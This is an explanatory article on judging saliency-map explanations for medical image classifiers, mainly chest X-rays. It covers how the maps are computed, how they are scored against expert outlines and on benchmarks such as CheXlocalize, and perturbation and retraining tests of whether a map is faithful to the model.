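# How to judge whether an AI explanation of a medical image is useful to a clinician

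## What a saliency map shows and three ways to judge it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label with a score. Given a chest X-ray, for example, it might return "pneumonia, 0.82". Most medical image classifiers are deep neural networks, which calculate the score through many steps of simple arithmetic, using millions of numbers set by training on labelled examples. The output doesn't include a reason. To supply something like one, developers often lay a saliency map over the X-ray. The map scores each pixel or region by its importance to the model's output. A saliency map shown in colour is called a heatmap, with warm colours where the pixels mattered most and cool colours where they mattered little. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes saliency maps as the most widely used form of AI explanation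 in their field.

Suppose the X-ray comes from a patient with a cough and a fever, the classifier returns 0.82 for pneumonia, and the heatmap highlights the lower right lung. The doctor has to decide how much weight to give the classifier's answer. What she can infer from the heatmap depends on how the software computed it, and there are several methods that can produce different heatmaps for the same X-ray.

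### How the software computes the map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the gradient to measure each pixel's importance. If S is the network's raw score for "pneumonia", the partial derivative ∂S/∂x is the rate at which S would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. The pixel's importance is the size of this rate without its sign, |∂S/∂x|. One backward pass through the network computes the values for all pixels, and nobody has to draw outlines or boxes first. These values measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

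*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which a gradient map misses an input that determined the output. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no importance, although x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 moved the output from 0 to 1. The same may happen in a pneumonia classifier that is already close to certain. The opacity responsible for the prediction can receive a low score because making it slightly denser barely changes the output.

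Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and fades the X-ray in by small steps. The software takes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance between its real value and its baseline value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the X-ray, x′ the baseline, F the model's output, and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full image). In the toy example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The pixel scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the sum to within 5% of that difference.

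With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero. Air in the lungs is dark on an X-ray, while fluid and bone are pale, so the method is biased towards pale structures regardless of how much the model uses dark ones.

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle comes from derivatives that change sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the intensity range looked best to them, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no ground truth to test against, so they judged by eye, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object. They conceded that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing would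 make the map look better but represent the network less accurately. Two heatmaps of the same scores can also give a doctor different impressions, depending on how they are coloured. A map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps the few extreme values (they suggest at the 99th percentile), and developers can either show negative scores separately or drop the sign.

Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, of where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last of these layers. They average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, then add up the weighted maps and set any negative values in the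 sum to zero. In the networks they used, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture. On an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The stretching produces soft blobs, whose smooth edges don't show where the edge of anything in the lung is.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell steeply, and the classifier labelled the picture "tennis ball", for the ball that was also in it. If a square over the lower right lung cut the pneumonia score from 0.82 to 0.30, that would be fairly direct, though not conclusive,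 evidence that the score depended on that area. The network was probably not trained on lungs covered by grey squares, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, for altered images in general, a score may drop simply because the picture has become unusual.

Two maps of the same prediction can differ widely. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps over 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches and 0 no relation. The three older methods they tried had lower correlations with the occlusion maps.

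### From pixels to regions

Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps are pixel-level explanations, with a separate score for every pixel. A region-based explanation marks whole segments, outlines or boxes. Grad-CAM and occlusion sit somewhere between, since they work in coarse blocks whose edges do not follow anatomy. XRAI, the method of Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues in *XRAI* (2019), converts pixel scores into regions in four steps:

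1. Cut the image into segments along its visible edges. XRAI does this six times, from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap and no single setting decides the result. It discards segments under 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels, so that both sides of an edge fall inside.
2. Score every pixel with Integrated Gradients, using a black baseline and a white one. Dark and pale pixels then have an equal chance of a high score.
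3. For each segment, add up the pixel scores and divide by the area.
4. Select the segment with the highest average, recompute the averages for the others over the area still uncovered, and repeat until the selection fills the image. The order of selection is the ranking of importance.

One reason to average pixel scores is that single scores are unreliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues built artificial two-pixel functions in which both pixels mattered equally at the point of interest. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, though the two scores always added up to 1. Averaging also lets contradictory scores cancel. In their illustration, adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the output for "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, so the scores in the dog's region must sum to −0.4, even though some are positive and others negative.

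On an X-ray, dividing by area can rank a small region above a larger one that contributes more in total. If a lung segment of 2,000 pixels has scores that sum to 0.30, and a hospital marker in the corner has 150 pixels and a sum of 0.06, the lung contributes five times as much. But the lung's average is 0.00015 per pixel and the marker's is 0.0004, so the marker ranks first. Whether this ranking is useful depends on what the doctor wants to know.

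A region's outline is also easy to overinterpret. The segmentation step uses only the image, so a crisp border around an opacity reflects contrast in the X-ray; only the ranking of regions comes from the classifier. XRAI's regions often match what people see as objects, but Kapishnikov and colleagues note that nothing in the algorithm selects for this. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to phone screens, adds that regions can leave out important detail, that raw values are not comparable between images, and that people need practice to read the heatmaps well. The warning about comparison applies to gradient-based maps generally, so equally red patches on two patients' films need not mean equal influence.

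The region step can also use pixel maps from methods other than Integrated Gradients. Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) fed several into it in an experiment on CT scans with and without contrast agent, described in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*. An experimenter can therefore test which form of map helps clinicians by keeping the pixel scores fixed and changing only whether readers see them as pixels or as regions.

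### Three questions about one heatmap

To test whether a heatmap marks the same place an expert would, a radiologist outlines the part of the film that shows the pneumonia (the expert mask), and software computes how well the heatmap overlaps with it. Any score of this overlap is called mask agreement. It is a proxy for plausibility, which is how convincing or medically sensible an explanation looks to a person. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the mask as the ground truth of an explanation. A truthful map may differ from what doctors expect because the model has a flaw or has picked up a pattern that doctors do not know.

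Whether the model used that place is a separate question. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output; Brocki and colleagues use "fidelity" and Jin and colleagues "truthfulness" for much the same thing. The usual tests alter or remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and record how the output changes. These tests are needed because models can rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but have no medical bearing on it. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, pneumonia classifiers have relied on signs of portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, and on image characteristics peculiar to one institution. If the classifier in the running case did this, a faithful map would highlight the corner of the film and score badly against the mask. A map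 that highlighted the lung instead would score well but be misleading. According to the review, the misleading map is the more worrying of the two because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking.

The last way to judge an explanation is by its effect on the doctor's decisions. An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves a clinician's decisions, speed or calibration (how well her confidence matches her chance of being right), compared with the same AI output without it. A trial that compares doctors who have the classifier and its heatmap with doctors who have neither measures the combined effect of both aids, and the label "pneumonia, 0.82" may account for all of any improvement. To isolate the heatmap's effect, a trial needs an AI-only arm, a group or condition in which clinicians see the AI's answer but no map.

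Usefulness is related to plausibility and faithfulness but does not follow from them. Jin and colleagues, who drew partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, report that physicians accept or reject the AI's suggestion according to how reasonable the map looks, tacitly assuming that the map is faithful to the model. Even a map that is both plausible and faithful adds little for a radiologist who had already seen the opacity. A map that highlights a hospital marker would fail any mask score, but it may help a good deal if the radiologist notices the marker and discounts the 0.82.

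### Who takes part in the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by the people and the task involved. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, and the paper's example is doctors performing diagnoses. Experts doing a shortened or partial version of the task also count. Medical studies could also borrow the paper's demanding baseline of how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

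Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people, but they do a simplified task and can be laypeople. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. In the Grad-CAM paper, for example, Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in a photograph each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse grid by a fine-grained gradient map, and 44.44% of the time with the fine-grained map alone.

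Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal score as a proxy for explanation quality, and no person performs a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated that kind of model or explanation, or when a method is still immature.

Later papers use these terms differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, uses "human-grounded" to mean useful to humans and "functionally-grounded" to mean accurately reflecting the model. Brocki and colleagues call mask scores "human-centric" and perturbation scores "model-centric", and part of the imaging literature also calls mask scores "human-grounded". Under the 2017 definitions that is a mistake, because nobody uses the heatmap during the test. An expert draws the outline beforehand, and a program counts the overlapping pixels. A mask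 score is therefore a functional proxy, as a perturbation score is. From here on, "human-grounded" has its 2017 meaning, and "mask agreement" refers to overlap scores.

| Question | Property | Usual test | Does anyone use the map during the test? | Class in the 2017 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would an expert mark the same area? | Plausibility | Mask agreement | No | Functionally grounded |
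| Did the model use this area? | Faithfulness | Alter pixels, record the output | No | Functionally grounded |
| Does the clinician decide better? | Usefulness | Clinicians read cases with the AI's answer, with and without the map | Yes | Application-grounded |

Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that the type of evaluation match the claim. For the chest X-ray, a high overlap score supports the claim that the heatmap covers the area a radiologist would outline. Testing whether radiologists diagnose pneumonia better with the heatmap requires radiologists. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) similarly calls for comparing doctors who diagnose with the system's help against a reasonable baseline.

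## Measuring agreement with areas drawn by experts

Researchers measure the overlap between a heatmap and an expert mask in several ways, and a heatmap can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Five scores for one heatmap

Suppose a heatmap has 16 cells, each with a value from 0 to 10, and the values add up to 50. A radiologist has outlined the four cells in bold as the lesion.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
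|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | **10** | **7** |
| D | 0 | 2 | **6** | **3** |

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a yes-or-no map, so the software picks a threshold and marks every cell at or above it. IoU is the number of cells that are both marked and in the mask, divided by the number that are marked, in the mask, or both, so a perfect match scores 1. With a threshold of 5, the software marks B3, C2, C3, C4 and D3. Three of these lie in the mask, and the marked cells and the mask together cover six cells, so the IoU is 3/6, or 0.50.

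The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, which here gives (2 × 3)/(5 + 4), or 0.67. It is a rescaled IoU (Dice = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU)), so both measures always rank two maps in the same order against a given mask. But Dice is higher than IoU for any partial overlap, so a Dice of 0.67 in one paper is equivalent to an IoU of 0.50 in another.

Pixel-level ROC area does not require choosing a single threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the fraction of mask cells the software marks against the fraction of other cells it marks, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random cell inside the mask is hotter than a random cell outside it, with ties counting half. The grid has 4 cells inside the mask and 12 outside, which makes 48 pairs. The inside cell is hotter in 43 of them, so the area is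 0.90. A random map would score about 0.5.

The pointing game uses only the hottest cell. Here that is C3, which lies inside the mask, so this map counts as a hit. The hit rate is the percentage of images that are hits. The last measure is the share of the total heat that falls inside the mask, which here is 26 of 50, or 52%. If the heat were spread evenly, the share would be 25%, because the mask covers a quarter of the grid.

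The heatmap does not require a threshold of 5, and changing the threshold changes the IoU. At 1 the IoU is 0.33, at 6 it is 0.60 (the highest this map can reach), and at 8 it is 0.20. Experimenters can fix the threshold in advance, derive it from the heat values alone, or search for the one that fits the masks best. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed threshold with a search for seven vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The search raised the Dice score by 11.8 percentage points for one model and by 0.4 for another. The paper recommends reporting both scores, which seems right, since a search that uses the masks raises the scores of some maps much more than others.

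The size of the lesion matters as well. Keep the heatmap and the threshold of 5, but shrink the lesion to one cell:

| Score | Lesion covers C3, C4, D3, D4 | Lesion covers C3 only | Lesion covers C4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pixel-level ROC area | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Share of heat in mask | 52% | 20% | 14% |

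When the lesion is C3 alone, the hottest cell is on the lesion, but the IoU falls to 0.20 because the blob is much larger than the lesion. The ROC area rises to a perfect 1.00 because no other cell is hotter. The share of heat inside the lesion drops to 20%, but that is over three times what an even spread would give one cell in 16, compared with about twice for the larger lesion. Moving the lesion one cell to the right turns the hit into a miss but leaves the IoU unchanged.

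ROC area also depends on how much empty film surrounds the lesion. If the 16 cells were part of a 100-cell film and the other 84 were cold, the ROC area for the four-cell lesion would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, while the other four scores would stay the same. Much of a chest X-ray is far from any given lesion, so a high pixel-level ROC area is fairly weak evidence that a heatmap has located the lesion.

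### The CheXlocalize benchmark

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) used IoU and the pointing game to test seven saliency methods. Their classifiers were trained on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital that had labels but no outlines. The test set, part of the CheXlocalize collection, has 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and the experiment covered ten findings.

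Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined every finding present on each film, and their outlines served as the ground truth. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years of experience, then outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. These three radiologists' agreement with the ground truth is the human benchmark, which indicates how high a score is reasonable to expect. The comparison was not quite even because the three radiologists knew which findings were present, whereas the heatmaps depended on what the classifier predicted. To compensate, the team left out films for which the classifier had produced no segmentation, so that missed diagnoses would not count against the heatmaps.

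The seven methods included Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The other four were Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, which combine the network's feature maps in other ways, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the network and divide it among the pixels. Every heatmap was an average over 30 saved versions of a network. This probably raised the methods' scores, because heatmaps from a single version fitted the outlines worse for all ten findings by IoU and for six by hit rate. The team also had to blur the pixel-level maps before computing IoU. For Integrated Gradients on one network, they averaged the scores over squares of 100 by 100 pixels, so the reported IoU describes a much smoother map than the method produces.

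Grad-CAM on a network design called DenseNet121 generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs in relative terms (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, list the hit rates for nine findings, and add the rate that a random choice of cell on an 8-by-8 grid would achieve:

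| Finding | Films | Random cell | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (pale patches in the lung) | 309 | 8.6% | 49.8% | 55.9% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 177 | 9.5% | 50.1% | 87.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 175 | 16.0% | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 35 | 10.4% | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 83 | 18.1% | 74.6% | about 77% |
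| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 297 | 20.2% | 81.8% | 95.7% |
| Lung lesion (such as a nodule or mass) | 14 | 8.9% | 29.0% | 85.0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 120 | 8.6% | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 10 | 7.5% | 39.2% | 100.0% |

The tenth finding was support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier detected them very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on a device only 35.5% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Accurate classification therefore does not guarantee that the heatmap highlights the right place.

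The relative gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% lower. These estimates are imprecise because they come from so few films (the interval for the hit rate runs from 35.3% to 91.7%), and the pneumothorax figures come from even fewer. The relation with size is better supported, because Saporta and colleagues also examined it across all the findings. Moving from the smallest to the largest example of a finding was associated with an increase of about 0.57 in Grad-CAM's IoU. Long, thin shapes and irregular ones scored worse. Some of this is arithmetic, as with the one-cell lesion above, but the same arithmetic applies to the radiologists, and the gap between them and Grad-CAM still widened for small lesions and complicated shapes. A radiologist who looked at the heatmaps found that they tended to be too large, to cross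 clear anatomical boundaries and to merge separate patches into one.

For atelectasis, the two metrics lead to opposite conclusions. Grad-CAM did significantly better than the radiologists by IoU but far worse by hit rate (50.1% against 87.0%). One plausible explanation is that radiologists agree on where atelectasis is centred but not on where it ends, so a large, vague blob can overlap with the ground truth as much as another radiologist's outline does. Saporta and colleagues recommend using both metrics, since IoU measures the extent of overlap and hit rate comes closer to measuring whether two people had the same abnormality in mind.

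They also found that the heatmaps matched the experts' areas better when the classifier was more confident, though the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings). A heatmap for a confident positive prediction might therefore be somewhat safer to rely on, but confidence would be a poor way to sort individual heatmaps into good and bad ones.

A low score also doesn't show whether the heatmap or the network is at fault. Grad-CAM's hottest point missed the lung lesion 71% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the film, and Grad-CAM may have correctly exposed a bad model. Or the network may have relied on the lesion while Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place, and a hospital might then reject a good model because of a bad heatmap. Both could also be at fault. Saporta and colleagues stress that their scores cannot separate these cases. They suspect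 that the heatmaps' coarseness is partly to blame, since each cell of Grad-CAM's grid covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels on a film about 2,000 pixels wide. That would explain trouble with small nodules, but the network could also be ignoring them.

### Newer models

The CheXlocalize results, published in October 2022, concern network designs from the 2010s, which have a fixed output for each finding. Many vision-language models instead compare an X-ray with a phrase such as "pleural effusion", and the software can build a heatmap from how strongly each part of the image matches the phrase. Luo and colleagues tested seven such models, without extra training for the task, on 12,601 cases from seven collections of chest X-rays.

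The model with the best results, CARZero, had a hit rate of 83.7% and an IoU of 36.5% on a collection of pneumonia films. For the patient with the cough and fever, a heatmap like this would probably have its hottest point in the right area but would be a poor guide to how far the pneumonia extends. CARZero's hit rate was 5.6% on a pneumothorax collection and averaged 33.4% on CheXlocalize, where its IoU was 15.5%. The CheXlocalize average is not evidence that heatmaps have got worse since the older Grad-CAM results, because it covers 13 findings, some very rare, and the older classifiers had trained specifically on films from the same hospital. The pattern by finding is similar to the Grad-CAM one, though, with CARZero reaching 86.6% for cardiomegaly and 14.4% for atelectasis.

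Across the seven models, those that classified better also located findings better, and classification accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in hit rate. Within a model, the relation was less dependable. Luo and colleagues report that models classified small or variable findings, such as nodules and calcifications, well but located them poorly. They suspect that the models rely on the film's overall appearance, but as with Grad-CAM, the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

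Gosai and colleagues asked language models that accept images to locate findings on the CheXlocalize films. They laid an 8-by-8 grid over each film, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. A hit normally required at least half of the cell to lie within the ground-truth outline. GPT-5, tested within a month of its August 2025 release, had an average hit rate of 49.7% over the nine findings. GPT-4 averaged 39.1% and MedGemma, a smaller model trained for medicine, averaged 17.7%. On the same findings, Grad-CAM averaged 59.9% and radiologists averaged 80.1%, but those figures are based on a single point instead of a cell.

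A cell named by a language model is a second answer, not a saliency map, and nothing ties it to the computation behind a diagnosis. But the experiment exposes a weakness in all mask scores. GPT-4 had a hit rate of 89.1% for cardiomegaly, almost as high as Grad-CAM's, because it consistently chose cells in the centre of the film. The heart is in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, so a model can score well from general anatomy without using the particular patient's image. GPT-5's choices varied more from film to film, in line with the ground truth, but its hit rate was lower, at 72.0%. A fixed map of where each finding usually occurs would be a more useful baseline for any mask score than a random cell, which is too easy to beat.

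Newer benchmarks also test localisation without heatmaps. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 vision-language models with 10,400 questions about 2,100 chest X-rays. The questions cover detecting a lesion, then judging and correcting its contour, then describing its attributes. Six medical experts reviewed the material. Testing these steps separately should make a failure easier to diagnose than a single overlap score does, because it distinguishes a wrong contour from a missed lesion.

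### How far experts agree on the area

The human benchmark in CheXlocalize also measures disagreement among radiologists. The benchmark radiologists' best average IoU was 0.720, for cardiomegaly, where the outline of the heart is fairly easy to see. For airspace opacity, the point a benchmark radiologist chose fell outside the ground-truth outline 44% of the time, although both groups of radiologists knew the opacity was there. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists use discretion in deciding where an abnormality ends, that they had no clinical context for these films, and that training differs between countries (the three benchmark radiologists had qualified in Vietnam).

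For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double that of the benchmark radiologists. This shows that Grad-CAM agreed more closely with the two radiologists who drew the ground truth than the three benchmark radiologists did. It doesn't establish that the heatmap located consolidation better than experts did, because Grad-CAM might have scored much lower if the other three had drawn the ground truth.

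Disagreement about borders lowers the IoU more when the lesion is small. If two radiologists draw identical squares of 10 by 10 pixels, but one is shifted a single pixel to the side, the IoU is 0.82. With squares of 2 by 2 pixels, the same shift gives 0.33. A low IoU for a small nodule can therefore come from slight differences between experts, and readers can't tell whether it does unless the study includes a human benchmark.

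Experts may also disagree about what the same area shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists one CT slice from each of 20 lung cancer screening cases. An occlusion map beside each slice highlighted the areas that most affected the AI's malignancy score. The radiologists drew rectangles around the highlighted areas and described them in the words they would use in a report. Their 1,009 annotations fell into 41 distinct areas, and the radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of these (12%).

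That figure overstates the disagreement because it counts only unanimous agreement among the radiologists who annotated an area. When the AI had classified the case correctly, the overall agreement rate was 72% for benign cases and 70% for malignant ones. The rate was lower when the AI had been wrong (66% for benign cases and 50% for malignant ones), but with five such cases the differences were not statistically significant. A single slice also lacks information that radiologists normally use. For example, a blood vessel in cross-section can look like a nodule until the reader scrolls to the next slice and sees it continue. Because the map directed the radiologists to certain areas and they knew the AI's decision, the study did not test whether they would have outlined the same areas unprompted.

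An overlap score does not show whether two experts marked an area for the same reason. If one radiologist circles a spot as a nodule and another circles it as a vessel, the intersection over union (IoU) of their outlines may be perfect. A heatmap over that spot would score well against either outline, but the doctor reading it would still not know whether the AI had responded to a nodule or a vessel.

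For some diagnoses, no single outline could contain all the evidence. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the absence of the normal pattern of lung tissue towards the edge of the chest. They judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a classifier that did the same would have good reason to use the ribs, which lie outside the outline of the heart. Edema can spread through both lungs without a clear border. Saporta and colleagues excluded pneumonia from their analysis because it is a clinical diagnosis, which depends on more than the X-ray. In the running example, the evidence includes the cough and the fever, which no radiologist can outline on an X-ray.

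### Where mask scores are the right test

Mask scores have practical advantages over tests with clinicians. Drawing the outlines is slow and expensive, but experts only have to do it once. Luo and colleagues and Gosai and colleagues both tested new models against the CheXlocalize outlines three years after their publication, without recruiting radiologists to draw new ones. The scores are also repeatable, since the same map, mask and threshold always produce the same number. A developer can use them to compare dozens of settings in an afternoon and discard a method that rarely comes near the lesion before asking any clinician to test it.

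Comparisons with expert outlines are most convincing for products designed to find abnormalities. Regulators distinguish computer-aided detection, which marks the location of a possible abnormality, from computer-aided diagnosis, which classifies it. If a detection product draws a box around a suspected nodule, the box is the output, so comparing it with expert outlines measures the product's accuracy directly. The radiologist needs to know whether the box contains a nodule, and can check by looking. How the software produced the box matters less to her than it would if the box were meant to explain a diagnosis.

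Even for these products, the five scores measure only part of performance, because they all require a lesion to compare the map with. The heatmap of a healthy chest also has a hottest pixel, but there is no lesion mask to compare it with. A detection product that marked something on every healthy film could therefore still have an excellent hit rate on the CheXlocalize films. Its developers would also have to count the false marks on films from healthy patients.

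## Testing whether the map reflects the model

When a heatmap misses a lesion that a radiologist outlined, either the classifier ignored the lesion or the saliency method highlighted the wrong area. To tell which, researchers have to alter the image, the network or the training data and check whether the outcome is consistent with the map.

### The perturbation test

If a heatmap is right about which pixels matter, hiding the hot ones should hurt the classifier much more than hiding the cold ones. Brocki and colleagues tested this on their CT slices in four steps:

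1. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores in the saliency map.
2. Mask the top 2.5% of pixels in every image, run the classifier on the masked images and record its accuracy. Then mask the next 2.5%, and so on.
3. Start again from the intact images and mask the least important pixels first.
4. Plot accuracy against the fraction masked for both orders, and measure the area between the two curves. This area is the fidelity score.

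This example of the calculation uses invented numbers for a pneumonia classifier, with steps of 25% to keep it short. Half of the test films show pneumonia, so a classifier that gets no information from the films is right 50% of the time.

| Fraction of pixels masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most important first | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy, least important first | 90% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
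| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 28 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area between the curves is 0.25 × (28 + 30 + 20), which is 19.5 percentage points, or a fidelity of 0.195. A random ranking would produce two curves that roughly coincide and a fidelity near zero. The highest possible score here is 0.30. A map would reach it if its hottest quarter of pixels contained everything the classifier needs, making the gap 40 points at all three middle steps. That maximum depends on the classifier's accuracy, so fidelity scores are hard to compare between classifiers.

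Many papers use related scores based on the classifier's confidence. For the deletion score, software removes pixels in order of their importance on the map, starting with the most important. The score is the area under the resulting confidence curve, so lower is better. For the insertion score, the software starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

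### Damage from the masking itself

A chest X-ray with a quarter of its pixels blacked out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail on it whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant value, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

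Brocki and colleagues' score partly corrects for the damage that masking does to the image, because subtracting one curve from the other removes some of the damage common to both masking orders. But the damage is not identical, because one order may cut out a compact patch while the other removes everything around it. Subtraction also fails if the damage is severe. Suppose the masks in the invented example looked so strange that accuracy fell to 50% after the first step in one order and to 55% in the other, and was 50% in both from then on. Fidelity would drop from 0.195 to about 0.013, even though the heatmap and the classifier had not changed.

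The value used to replace removed pixels can also act as evidence. Brocki and colleagues chose this value according to the label, using 0 (black) if the patient had received contrast agent, which makes blood vessels brighter, and 1 (white) if not. They wanted to erase any trace of the agent's presence or absence. But a blackened vessel may affect the network like a vessel without contrast agent, in which case the fill would add evidence for the wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

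*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine fills on 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of square patches. It concludes that the deletion score depends too much on the fill to be reliable, both for this network and for an older convolutional one. The insertion score was more stable, though less so on the transformer.

### Retraining after removal

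Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, in a method they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used the original network's maps to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. They judged a map better the more the new network's accuracy fell. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

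A test of the method used artificial data in which the informative inputs were known. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless numbers at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless numbers were removed, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the numbers were gone and removal reached the four informative ones.

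On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these small changes helped so much.

Retraining controls for the masked images being unlike the original training images, but the retrained network is no longer the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information.

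That ambiguity is serious when the pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital marker in the corner of the film, the kind of fault a hospital would most want to detect. Suppose the heatmap faithfully highlights the marker. If the experimenters erase it and train a new network, that network can learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR is therefore better suited to comparing saliency methods over a large collection of images than to checking one classifier's map.

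Another problem is that the shape of the hole can reveal the label, as described in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map leads the software to cut out the object, but this leaves a hole on the same side, which a retrained network can learn to detect. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map looks bad. On X-rays, a hole shaped like an enlarged heart could reveal cardiomegaly in the same way.

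To test how much the holes reveal, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the outlines of the holes, without any image content. On a standard set of small photographs, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full pictures.

### Filling the holes less visibly

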